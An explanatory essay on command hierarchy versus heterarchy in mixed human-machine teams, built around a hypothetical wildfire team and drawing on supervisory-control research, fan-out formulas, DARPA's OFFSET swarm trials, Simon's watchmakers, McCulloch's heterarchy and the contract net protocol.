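# Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Teams of Humans and Machines

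## Mixed teams of people and machines

A human-autonomy team is a group in which at least one person and at least one autonomous machine work interdependently towards a shared goal. Firefighters and search drones can form one, as can a pilot and an uncrewed aircraft. Researchers also use overlapping terms such as human-machine teaming and human-AI teaming. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) find applications in defence, health care, robotics and industrial automation.

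Every team needs some understanding of who directs whom. In a hierarchy, members keep the same ranking of authority in every situation. In a heterarchy, members are unranked or can be ranked in several ways, so the leader changes with the situation. In *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, the engineer Guy André Boy (2020) describes the change under way in aviation as a shift from an army to an orchestra.

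A hypothetical wildfire team has three people and nine machines. The incident commander runs the whole response, and two sector leads are each responsible for half of the fire ground. One of the machines is a planning agent, a program that uses forecasts, maps and camera images to work out who should go where next. The other eight are drones that search for flames and can each drop a small load of water.

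### Automation and autonomy

An agent is a person or machine that perceives, decides and acts towards a goal. A commander and a drone are both agents, but a radio is not. A thermostat is arguably an agent too, so researchers also distinguish automation from autonomy.

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, reserve "automation" for technology that does a narrow, well-defined job within limits that a designer or operator set beforehand. An autonomous machine governs itself to some degree. It adapts, learns, and may cope with situations nobody designed it for. In their example, a pilot sets a heading on an autopilot with as little worry as a passenger picking a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a human wingman. The pilot's life depends on the machine in both cases, but the pilot can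 predict and check what the autopilot does, whereas flying with the drone means giving up control and trusting it to help when needed.

Researchers disagree about how sharp the line between automation and autonomy is. Chen and colleagues treat autonomy as a higher level of automation, so the difference is one of degree. Engineers often use a ten-level scale. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the machine proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves; at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto; at level 7 it acts and then informs the person; at level 10 it ignores the person. One common convention is that partial autonomy starts at level 5. By that convention, a drone that only marks hot spots on a map is automated, while one that proposes a water drop and waits thirty seconds for an objection is partly autonomous.

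Lyons and colleagues go further and argue that the distinction depends on the observer, because all machines are deterministic and algorithmic underneath. Determinism gives that conclusion little support. A sector lead who cannot tell where a drone will fly next is not helped by knowing that its program could, in principle, have only one output. Predictability to the other members is what matters for a team, and it does depend partly on who those members are and what they know.

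### When a machine counts as a member

Most definitions of a human-autonomy team require that its members share a goal, depend on one another, and each have a distinct role. Researchers disagree about what else to require, and the idea of a shared goal is itself complicated.

Researchers disagree about how much autonomy the machine needs. Chen and colleagues rate human-autonomy teaming as high in autonomy and human-machine teaming as low to medium. The level-5 threshold is less strict, since it includes machines that need approval for every action.

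On a stricter view, people and a machine form a team only if the people regard the machine as a member with its own role, rather than a tool. In experiments, people who saw a machine as a teammate have tended to work better with it than people who saw it as a tool, so the attitude is worth measuring. But making it a condition of membership is awkward, because the same eight drones, with the same software and jobs, could be team members under one crew and tools under the next. It seems better to treat recognition as something that helps a team work, and to decide membership by what the people and machines do.

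Some definitions also require the machine to do teamwork as well as its own job, which means communicating and adjusting to others as a human colleague would. A machine can be sociable without being autonomous, and vice versa. Lyons and colleagues compare two examples, neither of which makes a very good teammate: Paro, a robotic baby seal that people respond to warmly but that has almost no autonomy, and a warehouse cart that plans its own work and steers around people but has no social relationship with them.

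On the shared goal, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* that people often struggle to state their goals explicitly. A commander who tells the planning agent to "protect the town" has left out the firebreak, the reservoir and the safety of the sector leads, which a human deputy would have understood without being told.

### Control, authority, responsibility and accountability

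Everyday speech runs these four words together. In a mixed team they can belong to four different members.

Control is the actual power to steer a situation in the direction one wants. A car's cruise control has control over speed when it keeps the car at the set speed while the driver's foot is off the pedals.

Authority is the recognised right to decide or direct others in a given matter. An airline captain may take over from the co-pilot at any moment, even when the co-pilot is flying better.

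Responsibility is a duty, given in advance, to see that something goes as it should. A parent who leads a small child across a busy road is responsible for both of them.

Accountability is the duty to answer for a decision and its results. If an inexperienced co-pilot causes an accident, investigators will usually expect the captain to answer for it too, regardless of who was flying.

Suppose a drone drops its water on the wrong slope. The drone controlled the release, a sector lead had the authority to approve the drop, and the commander was responsible for the whole operation. A person must then account for the mistake. Lou and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot be entirely responsible for decisions or actions, which leaves open how the human members should divide the remaining responsibility. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control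 over Effective Systems*, treat accountability as a separate concept that needs to be related to control, authority and responsibility.

Under a widely used design rule, nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability, where ability includes time and equipment as well as skill. A sector lead who is responsible for half the fire has too little authority if the drones obey only the planning agent. A planning agent has more authority than ability if it is allowed to order an evacuation but has no means of knowing whether the road is open.

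Having authority is also different from having the right to reassign it. The planning agent might have authority to move drones between sectors, while only the commander can grant or withdraw that authority. A team can therefore let its members take turns leading while one person decides when the lead changes.

### Interdependence and coordination

Team members are interdependent when one member's work relies on, or gains from, another's. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines interdependence more technically, starting from capacity, which is the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources an agent needs to do an activity competently alone. An agent that lacks any of these is dependent. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that the parties to a joint activity use to manage their dependencies.

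Some of these dependencies are "hard", meaning that the work cannot go ahead without them. If the commander cannot see behind a ridge, only a drone's camera can supply the view. Others are "soft", meaning that they are not required but can improve the work, and a plan that lists only who needs whom will miss them. For example, a drone in the eastern sector might pass a wind reading to the western lead, who could manage without it but will place people more safely with it.

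A remedy for one dependency can create another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog leads because the person cannot see the way, but the person now has to control where the dog goes. Drones do the same to the fire team. They extend the commander's sight, but somebody has to tell them where to look and keep their batteries charged. Supervisory control, in which people allocate tasks to machines and then monitor them, can easily hide this added work, because a list of allocated tasks does not show the relations between the tasks.

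Coordination is the management of these dependencies. Johnson and colleagues take this from the researchers Malone and Crowston, who defined it in 1994 as "managing dependencies between activities". They also draw on three patterns that the organisation theorist Thompson described in 1967, which the drones can illustrate:

- Pooled: each drone searches its own square of the map and the results add up.
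- Sequential: one drone finds a fire and another then drops water on it.
- Reciprocal: two drones attack the same flank, and each has to keep adjusting to what the other has just done.

The pooled search needs hardly any coordination once somebody has drawn the squares, while the joint attack needs it continuously. Johnson and colleagues consider the three patterns relevant but too coarse for people and machines that work closely on a single task and whose relation may change from one minute to the next.

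Boy expects that the more autonomous the members of a group become, the more coordination rules the group needs to stay stable, even though more capable machines might seem to need less coordination. If eight drones choose their own targets instead of going only where somebody sends them, their movements are harder to predict, and they could all choose the same target.

### Complexity, dynamism and the gap between plan and work

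Complexity is the number of elements in a situation and of the relations among them. Textbooks sometimes count only the elements, as OpenStax's *External environments and industries* does when it measures the complexity of a company's surroundings by the number of competitors, suppliers, customers and so on. The relations matter at least as much for a team. Three people form three pairs who might need to talk, while the twelve members of the fire team form 66. A major purpose of organising a team is to ensure that most of those pairs never need to talk.

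Dynamism is the rate at which the elements of a situation change. Some writers treat it as part of complexity, but OpenStax puts it on a separate scale from stable to unstable, which is more useful. A slow fire among villages, power lines and farms is complex without being very dynamic. A grass fire on one bare hillside in gusting wind is the opposite. Planning helps a good deal with the first fire but less with the second, which may change before anyone has read the plan.

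Boy distinguishes a task, which somebody prescribes, from an activity, which is what people actually do. For example, a drone may be scheduled to refill at a lake, but smoke covers the lake, so the sector lead sends the drone to a swimming pool instead. Refilling at the lake was the task and refilling at the pool was the activity, so an account of the operation based only on the plan would be wrong.

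Boy thinks procedures and automation both work well in the situations their designers foresaw, but outside those situations their rigidity quickly leads to instability, and somebody then has to solve a problem. He likewise divides coordination into the part that a plan prescribes, which he compares to a composer's score, and the part that happens during the work, which he compares to a conductor's direction. Nobody can observe an activity until people carry it out, so his approach is to put experienced operators into realistic simulations while a system is still being designed and watch what they do with it.

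### From autopilots to teams of agents

These problems appeared early in aviation. The Boeing 247 airliner flew with an autopilot in 1933, and for decades such devices held one quantity at a time, such as speed or heading. From the early 1980s, manufacturers added guidance systems that handled several quantities together, and then systems that managed navigation. Boy puts the time scales at roughly half a second for the basic autopilot's feedback loop, 15 seconds for guidance and a minute for navigation. Meanwhile, the flight crew of an ocean-crossing airliner shrank from five to two, as the radio navigator, the navigator and the flight engineer left in turn. The remaining pilots now mainly managed the systems that controlled the aircraft's path, rather than controlling it themselves. Boy's claim that everything went right once people understood this change seems too strong, since one of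 his later examples is a mid-air collision.

That example concerns TCAS, an onboard device that warns of a converging aircraft and advises the pilot to climb or descend. Such orders had previously come from air traffic controllers. With TCAS, authority moved from the ground to the aircraft and from a person to a machine, and a pilot could in principle receive one order from the controller and another from TCAS. Boy attributes the 2002 collision at Überlingen to incorrect use of TCAS. He directed PAUSA, a French project on sharing authority in the airspace, which analysed the accident at length. His comparison with the orchestra came out of that work.

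Researchers were writing about programs as "team players" in the 1990s, but the term "human-autonomy team" became common only in the late 2010s. Chen and colleagues note that most of the studies have taken place in laboratories, so there is much less evidence from real operations. Language models then widened the range of possible team members. By April 2025, Lou and colleagues had described software agents that planned and carried out multi-step work, including web searches, running code and customer support. They expect such agents to make teams less hierarchical, because expertise no longer matches position in the organisation chart.

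In 2026 machine agents also work in groups outdoors, with mixed success. In September XPRIZE (2026), a non-profit that runs technology prizes, named the awardees of its $11 million wildfire competition, which had one track for detection from space and another for autonomous response. In *How to win an XPRIZE*, Mouallem reported from the autonomous track's final in Alaska. During an eight-hour trial, each team's machines had ten minutes to find and put out a fire hidden somewhere in 1,000 square kilometres, without attacking a decoy barbecue or campfire. The defence company Anduril missed its first two test fires. Nobody won the grand prize, but Anduril received $2.2 million and a drone swarm from the University of Bristol won $500,000 (Attwood, 2026, *Award for Bristol drones that target wildfires with autonomous response*).

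The rules left machines to find the fire, assess it and make the drop. But when Anduril's second attempt failed, people made the important decision about what to do next. The judges offered the company three options (withdraw, demonstrate only the firefighting drones, or try once more), and it chose to try again. This division of labour was manageable on a test range, where Mouallem saw volunteers standing by to put out whatever the machines missed.

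The invented team of twelve has no such volunteers. Suppose the wind turns at dusk, the commander's radio link fails, and a drone in the eastern sector detects fire crossing the road into the west. The planning agent has the most complete information about the whole fire, the western lead knows the terrain there, and the eastern lead has the only drones with water left. The team must then settle who may direct whom, and the answer may differ from what it would have been an hour earlier.

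## Command hierarchy

A command hierarchy is a fixed ranking of authority, usually in the shape of a tree. One member is at the top, and every other member has exactly one immediate superior. The organisation theorist Herbert Simon, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), calls this a "formal hierarchy", in which each unit has a boss who answers directly to the boss of the larger unit around it. In the wildfire team, the commander directs the two sector leads and the planning agent, and each lead directs four drones. The team therefore has 11 command links, although 66 pairs of members could communicate.

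A tree does not rank every member against every other. The two leads are equals, and the western lead has no authority over the eastern drones. A tree can also survive the loss of its top member. If the commander's radio fails and the eastern lead takes over, the team is still a hierarchy as long as it uses the same order of succession in every emergency. It is no longer a hierarchy if command goes to whichever lead has the better view of the fire.

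People also use the word "hierarchy" for things that involve no command. One is the nesting of parts, as when a body contains organs and organs contain cells. Another is layered control software. In a drone, a route planner sends headings to an autopilot, which sends speeds to the motors, and these layers are the same whoever commands the drone. A third is status. A veteran sector lead may have more influence in a discussion than a newly appointed commander, but has no right to give the commander orders.

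### Simon's watchmakers

Simon's paper is about nesting and contains a famous argument for why nesting is so common. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 parts each, and customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora fits ten parts into a stable subassembly, ten of those into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies per watch, but when the phone rings he loses only the one he is working on.

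Simon supposes a probability of 0.01 that the phone rings while either man is adding a part. Tempus then has a chance of 0.99 to the power of 1,000, about 44 in a million, of finishing a watch he has started. Hora has a chance of 0.99 to the power of 10, about nine in ten, of finishing a subassembly. Simon compares their working times by multiplying three ratios:

- Hora completes 111 assemblies for each one that Tempus completes, which gives 1/111.
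- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about 5, which gives 20.
- Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes.

The product is about 3,600, which Simon rounds to 4,000. This is too high because he counts five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, when nine in ten attempts are completed and take ten. If every part added is counted, Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions per watch and Hora about 1,170, so the ratio is nearer 2,000, still far more than Simon's argument needs.

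Simon concludes that complex systems evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, which is why most complex systems in nature consist of parts within parts. He suggests, half seriously, that empires work the same way. When Alexander the Great died, his empire broke up into some of the large units that had composed it.

None of this shows that a team needs a chain of command. Hora's subassemblies hold together because of how they fit, without one giving orders to another. Simon's definition of hierarchy explicitly includes systems without subordination, and he remarks that even in human organisations "the formal hierarchy exists only on paper". His parable supports building a team out of groups that can survive an interruption. The team has Hora's advantage if the four eastern drones can keep fighting the eastern fire when the commander's radio fails. It would have the same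 advantage if those drones had no boss at all. A team with a strict chain of command can lack this advantage. If every drone must wait for the commander's word before every drop, one broken radio link stops the whole team, much as one interruption undid all of Tempus's work on an unfinished watch.

Simon's idea of a "nearly decomposable" system, from the same paper, is more useful for designing a chain of command. The parts of such a system interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. His example is a well-insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, while the rooms take days to even out. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is therefore enough to measure the temperature throughout the building.

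By analogy, a commander can manage with one summary per sector as long as the drones that affect one another most are in the same sector. Suppose half the drones only searched and the other half only dropped water. If one lead had all the searchers and the other had all the water carriers, the command structure would still be a tree, but every fire would need both leads.

### Machines as subordinates

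Designers usually put machines at the bottom of the hierarchy, under supervisory control. A supervisor plans the mission and changes the aircraft's goals when necessary. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) contrasts this with manual control, in which a person flies the aircraft. Manual control takes more attention, so one person can handle fewer vehicles.

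A supervised machine's level of automation describes how much it may do alone. On the ten-level scale, a machine at level 5 acts only if its supervisor approves, which is management by consent. At level 6, it acts unless the supervisor vetoes the action within a set time, which is management by exception. The difference matters a great deal in a hierarchy because it determines what the machine does when the supervisor does not respond. If the lead is busy, level 5 drones hover while the fire spreads, and level 6 drones make drops that nobody has considered. If the radio fails, level 5 drones stop dropping water, while level 6 drones continue unsupervised.

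The lead outranks the drones under both rules. But a veto that expires after thirty seconds is useful only to the extent that the lead can judge the drop in that time, perhaps while three other drones' countdowns are running.

A team can use different levels for different tasks. *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)* (Shively, 2021) describes NASA's use of "working agreements", which set in advance how a machine will involve its operator. The machine may act and then inform the operator, act unless the operator intervenes, or offer several options to choose from. The fire team might let drones choose their own routes, give the operator thirty seconds to veto drops on open hillside, and require the operator's consent anywhere near people.

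"Plays" give the supervisor a different kind of flexibility. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, take the idea from a sports team's playbook. The supervisor and the machines share a model of the work that divides each task into smaller ones, and the supervisor can delegate at whichever level suits the situation. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, had already applied the playbook to groups of unmanned vehicles. A sector lead might call "hold the road" and leave the drones to work out the rest, or call the same play but name the drones and forbid any drop near the bridge. The short call takes a couple of seconds, while the longer one takes more attention but makes surprises less likely.

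In Shively's version, a play also specifies what the operator is going to do. NASA tried this in a simulation where people on the ground helped aircraft divert to another airport. Participants rated the new system 8.5 out of 9 for overall preference, and one said that without it they had sometimes been too busy to look at the paper checklist. Measured workload fell from 2.3 to 1.7, but the drop was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). The new system also explained its recommendations and let people change the weights behind them, so the results can't be attributed to plays alone.

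### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can manage at once. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) derive it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is the average time a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable threshold. Interaction time is the average time a person needs to restore the robot's performance to its best.

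Suppose a drone can fly for 90 seconds before it needs attention, and then takes 15 seconds of a lead's time. While that drone flies unattended, the lead can deal with 90 / 15 = 6 others. Adding back the original drone makes seven:

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 90 / 15 + 1 = 7

Each drone takes up 15 seconds of every 105-second cycle, a seventh of the lead's time, so seven drones would take up all of it. One person therefore could not supervise all eight drones in the fire team, even in theory. Two leads with four drones each would be busy 57% of the time. That seems a sensible margin, since Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. With a fifth drone, each lead would be busy 71% of the time.

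The formula applies to identical robots that work independently. For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with the rest of the group. The assumption of independence is harder to drop, because two drones attacking the same flank can get in each other's way, and then a problem with one soon affects the other.

The formula also omits the time drones spend waiting for help. A drone may have to wait because the lead is busy with another drone or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting time to the interaction time in the denominator. If the drones wait 15 seconds on average, fan-out falls from seven to 90 / 30 + 1 = 4.

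In the test, 12 people each supervised four simulated military aircraft in two half-hour sessions. The software had four versions. The most basic showed the schedule as a table, and another drew it as a timeline. A third also pointed out busy periods ahead and recommended changes, while the most automated version armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Allowing for waiting cut the estimated fan-out by 36% with the most automated version and by up to 67% with the others, so management by exception reduced the problem but did not remove it.

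Failure to notice a problem caused 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. The version that recommended changes did surprisingly badly, because people became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the four versions is uncertain, but the importance of unnoticed problems probably isn't due to the small sample.

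*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) adds a further correction by distinguishing how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the achieved fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between ability and estimate widens. If a drone can work alone for 90 seconds but its lead trusts it for only 45, the lead will check it about twice as often as necessary and, by the simple formula, can manage four drones instead of seven. In the study's test, the two most common models both overestimated fan-out.

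### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known field trials of these ideas came from OFFSET, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2017. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on its final exercise, in November 2021, at an army training site built to resemble a town. A commander in a virtual-reality headset, with no direct view of the robots, sent small drones and ground vehicles to search buildings and deal with simulated enemies. On the main measurement days, the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles available and added 30 to 125 simulated ones.

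The commander directed the vehicles largely by calling plays. The team wrote a mission plan beforehand, and the commander triggered its stages one at a time. Between stages, the commander could order a tactic, such as surveying a building, and could name specific vehicles, name a group, or let a dispatching program choose suitable vehicles nearby. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander could select a play and make minor adjustments, as a quarterback would, but could not drive each vehicle.

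Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Software used these measurements to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. The average was about 47. Only 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, were in the overload range, and the longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. Adams and colleagues emphatically answer yes to the question in their title.

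That answer needs some qualification. The study had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated the visual workload using average values from a model of a different task. This is a serious gap, since one commander rated vision as the largest part of the job. The "swarm commander" was also somewhere in the middle of the team's own chain of command. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards, ran the dispatching program and often chose which tactics the commander should issue.

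Mass launches and faults seem to have contributed more to overload than the number of robots did. On 16 November, visitors watched for the first 35 minutes while the commander tried to get every vehicle moving at once. The vehicles blocked one another, and 16% of the estimates reached overload, compared with under 5% after the visitors left. The longest overload came the next day, when the radio network kept failing in high winds and the commander struggled to get the system to accept any orders. Fan-out cannot capture these effects because it uses average times.

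One commander described feeling "red lined" when the automatic choice of vehicles became unreliable. The program would assign real and simulated drones to the same job, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The commander therefore had to pick vehicles by hand, a task that plays are supposed to automate.

On the last day, both commanders worked at once, one taking the west of the town and the other the east. The team had 140 real vehicles in the launch area, its largest number, yet the one commander whose workload the team recorded never reached overload. Having a second commander may have helped, but so may the network failures, which left long periods with little to do. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team's final-phase experiment on whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

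The number of vehicles a supervisor oversees can change, as it did in the OFFSET swarm, where vehicles kept dropping out and rejoining. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people to watch seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort. When the number of drones fell slightly from one clip to the next, people tended to report more effort than when it stayed the same. When it rose slightly, they reported the same effort or less. This pattern disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, although accuracy dropped after large increases.

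Hunt and colleagues interpret this as a mental reset and count it as support for their third hypothesis. As first stated, however, that hypothesis predicted larger shifts in workload after larger jumps, which is nearly the opposite of what happened. The experiment also covers only watching, most of which, they note, software can do. Still, the result suggests that a lead who has just handed over two drones may not feel the benefit immediately.

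### The case for one chain of command, and the case against

A command tree makes it easy to find somebody who must answer for a decision. After a bad drop, an investigator can trace responsibility from the drone to the sector lead to the commander at the top. But a commander who cannot see behind the ridge can be held responsible for a mistake they were unable to prevent, and defining the hierarchy more clearly does not solve this problem.

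A tree also ensures that someone can settle any dispute between two members, because they either share a superior or one is above the other. And since each member has only one superior, nobody should receive contradictory orders, as a pilot could from TCAS and a controller. But the common superior may be slow or wrong, and every dispute along the road between the two sectors goes to the same commander. A sensible compromise is to let the two leads settle small matters between themselves and tell the commander afterwards. This preserves the ranking because the commander can still overrule them.

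A command hierarchy has few links, which keeps communication manageable but makes some routes long. If every message follows the chain of command, a wind reading from an eastern drone passes through the eastern lead, the commander and the western lead before it reaches a western drone. If each of them takes 15 seconds to pass it on, the reading arrives 45 seconds late. The drones can avoid this delay by sharing wind readings directly while still taking orders only from their own leads, because the right to inform somebody is different from the right to give orders.

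The bottleneck is a more serious problem. Fan-out measures it, and one response is to add layers. If every supervisor could handle seven subordinates, one layer of leads under the commander would reach 49 drones, and two layers would reach 343. NASA has explored a similar arrangement for civil drones, in which a "fleet area manager" oversees several operators who each look after a number of aircraft. But each layer needs more people and adds delay. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, warns that the lag between human and machine decisions worsens as an operation adds machines.

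The alternative is to let the machines do more by themselves. If the drones could fly unattended for 180 seconds instead of 90, fan-out would rise from 7 to 13. But this takes decisions away from the top of the hierarchy, and if the machines do enough by themselves, the lead's authority consists mainly of the right to interrupt.

Critics also object that a hierarchy has a single point of failure. In the OFFSET trials, each network restart meant restarting every vehicle and the dispatching program, but a team of equals using the same network would have stopped too. The weakness specific to hierarchy is that members may need permission from somebody they cannot reach. The usual remedies are standing orders and a fixed line of succession, which work well when the commander is plainly out of action but less well when the radio cuts in and out, because a deputy who loses contact may take command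 while the commander is still giving orders to others.

Finally, information gets lost on the way up. No commander could look at everything that eight drones record, so the leads have to summarise, and the Australian article notes that leaving things out can misrepresent the operation. The best reply, based on Simon's building, is that one reading per sector is enough when the sectors hardly affect each other. That may well be true of the fire on most afternoons. But at dusk, when the wind is turning, the eastern lead can accurately report that the eastern flank is holding and two drones are out of water, and leave out the sparks blowing across the road because they have left the eastern sector.

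## Heterarchy

In a heterarchy, the wildfire team could change who directs whom when sparks cross the road. The western lead might direct the eastern drones while the fire threatened the west, then hand them back. The modern use of the word "heterarchy" began with a five-page paper about nerve cells, and people now use the word for teams, companies and whole societies.

### From circular preferences to changing ranks

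In *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch (1945) treated every purposeful act as a closed circuit in which signals go out, the act changes something, and the change returns as a new signal. When an animal can't do two things at once, the circuit for the preferred act inhibits the other circuit.

Suppose an animal prefers A to B and B to C. McCulloch draws the circuits for these preferences as nested loops, with A outermost, C innermost, and each loop inhibiting the ones inside it. The diagram fits on flat paper without lines crossing. He calls this a hierarchy of values, and it has a top because the animal prefers one goal to all the others.

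Now suppose the animal also prefers C to A. However the diagram is drawn on flat paper, the line by which C inhibits A has to cross B's loop. On the surface of a doughnut, the line can avoid the crossing by going through the hole. According to McCulloch, six nerve cells are enough to build such a network.

He inferred that no single scale can measure the three values. If each had a number v, the preferences would require

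v(A) > v(B) > v(C) > v(A)

and v(A) would have to be greater than itself. An animal like this has no highest good, and a theory that assumes a single scale will mispredict at least one of its choices. McCulloch called its set of values a heterarchy. He thought the circle was evidence of a higher kind of consistency, rather than of confusion.

The arithmetic is sound, but the last step is less well supported. An animal that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might give up a little at each swap and end up with what it started with, but worse off. Recorded choices could also form a circle because the animal made mistakes or changed its mind between choices. McCulloch says that experiments had found circular preferences under constant conditions, but he cites none of them. His network shows that a very simple nervous system could produce such choices, but not that real ones do.

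The computer scientist Michael Arbib points out in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values* that the dictionary meaning of "heterarchy" was rule by a foreigner, but McCulloch's sense caught on. By 1972 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two founders of artificial intelligence research, were using the word for programs whose subroutines can call one another, with none permanently in charge.

The anthropologist Carole Crumley brought the idea to the study of societies. Archaeologists had tended to assume that societies progress from small and simple to large and complex, and measured complexity by counting administrative levels. Crumley objected that this confuses hierarchy with order. *Rethinking Rank and Privilege in Human Societies* (Crumley, 2025) still uses her 1979 definition almost unchanged: elements form a heterarchy when they are unranked or could be ranked in many ways, "depending on systemic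 requirements".

McCulloch was describing one creature's preferences among acts, while Crumley describes relations among people and institutions. In both uses, no single order holds throughout. Crumley's encyclopedia entry *Heterarchy* (2007) adds that, mathematically, hierarchy is a special case of heterarchy. That may suit a general theory of society, but if every chain of command is also a heterarchy, calling a team a heterarchy tells readers very little about it. For teams, it is more useful to reserve the word for structures without a constant ranking.

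### A test for any team

To find out which structure a team has, list the situations it meets and write down who may overrule whom in each. If the same order appears every time, the team is a hierarchy. If nobody can ever overrule anybody, it is a flat team, which is the unranked case in Crumley's definition. If the order varies, or runs in a circle, the team is a heterarchy in the fuller sense. Here are three ways in which the wildfire team might decide about water drops along the road:

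| Situation | Fixed chain of command | Flat team | Changing lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire stays east of the road | Commander, then eastern lead | Nobody outranks anybody | Eastern lead, then western lead |
| Fire crosses into the west | Commander, then eastern lead | Nobody outranks anybody | Western lead, then eastern lead |
| Smoke hides the road from both leads | Commander, then eastern lead | Nobody outranks anybody | Planning agent, then the two leads |

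The list should record what happens when members disagree, since titles can mislead. A fixed line of succession doesn't count as a change of order, because the members who remain keep the same ranking.

Authority can run in a circle within a single situation too. Suppose the planning agent decides which drones each lead gets, a lead decides where those drones drop their water, and a drone may refuse any route from the planning agent that would cause a collision. The planning agent then outranks the lead, who outranks the drone, which outranks the planning agent. This works as long as each has the final say over a different matter. If all three had authority over the same drop, a dispute among them would never end.

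A matrix organisation gives many employees two bosses, typically the head of their department and the manager of their current project. If the project manager wins arguments about deadlines and the department head wins arguments about technical standards, which of them ranks higher depends on the issue, and this part of the company is a heterarchy. The chief executive, who can overrule both on anything, is still at the top of a hierarchy.

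A market is flat because no buyer or seller outranks the others in general, but contracts create small, temporary rankings. A builder may direct an electrician on one job and work under the same electrician on the next. *Heterarchy* (2017), a work with the same title as Crumley's entry, counts markets, some firms and legal systems as heterarchies because they have more than one governing principle.

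A swarm whose members all follow the same local rules is flat. Its members may coordinate by stigmergy, in which a mark one member leaves in the environment prompts another to act, as with ants' scent trails. But a swarm can also be hierarchical for some purposes. In the OFFSET swarm, a commander could order any vehicle to a building.

A holarchy is made of "holons", the writer Arthur Koestler's term for things that are both wholes and parts. A factory cell, for example, is a whole made of machines and also a part of the factory. Like the parts of Simon's watches, holons can be nested without the larger ones commanding the smaller ones. But if every larger holon always commands the ones inside it, the holarchy is a hierarchy. Some designs have no subordination at all, an arrangement that *Evolution of holonic control architectures towards Industry 4.0* (Cardin, Derigent and Trentesaux, 2018)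 calls an isoarchy.

Engineers have a stricter test. *Semi-heterarchical Allocation and Routing Processes in FMS Control* (Berger, Sallez and colleagues, 2009) draws an arrow from each decision-maker to every other that it can direct. The system is a heterarchy if one can get from any member to any other by following the arrows. McCulloch's circle passes this test, but a flat team fails because no member can direct another. The test therefore excludes some systems that Crumley's definition includes.

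A single diagram of the wildfire team can show the arrows for all situations. If the two leads take turns directing each other, arrows run both ways between them. But if the commander can always overrule both, no arrow runs back up to the commander. Berger and colleagues call such a structure semi-heterarchical, because part of it is a full heterarchy but the whole is not. Most mixed teams that let members take turns leading will probably be semi-heterarchical.

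### Bidding for tasks

Members of a heterarchy have no fixed superior to hand out work, so they need another way to divide it. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes one for networks of computers. Any computer with a job to give out becomes the manager for that job, and any computer that takes it on becomes the contractor. The same computer can be a manager for one job while being a contractor for another.

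At dusk, the four western drones are out of water, and so are drones 1 and 2 in the east. Drone 1 detects a small new fire west of the road. Under Smith's protocol, the drones would deal with it as follows:

1. Drone 1 announces the job to all the others. The announcement gives the position of the fire, who may bid (any drone with water and enough charge to get back), what a bid must contain (time to arrival) and a deadline of five seconds.
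2. Drones 3 and 4 are the only ones that qualify. Drone 3 bids 40 seconds and drone 4 bids 50.
3. Drone 1 awards the job to drone 3.
4. Drone 3 drops its water and reports the result to drone 1.

The auction takes five messages: an announcement, two bids, an award and a report. Under a strict chain of command, the two leads would have had to go through a commander whose radio had failed. In the auction, a drone with no water directs a drone that has some for one job, and they may swap roles on the next. The team can also keep its rule about consent for drops near people, because the auction doesn't have to determine whether a drop is allowed.

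In Smith's example of a sensor network that tracks vehicle traffic, managers and sensors choose each other, and each side evaluates the other's offer by its own criteria. The managers select sensors spread widely over their area, while each sensor selects the nearest manager to make communication easier. Smith argues that a single number for a job's priority would not generally be enough, partly because importance may not fit on one scale. McCulloch had said much the same about values 35 years earlier.

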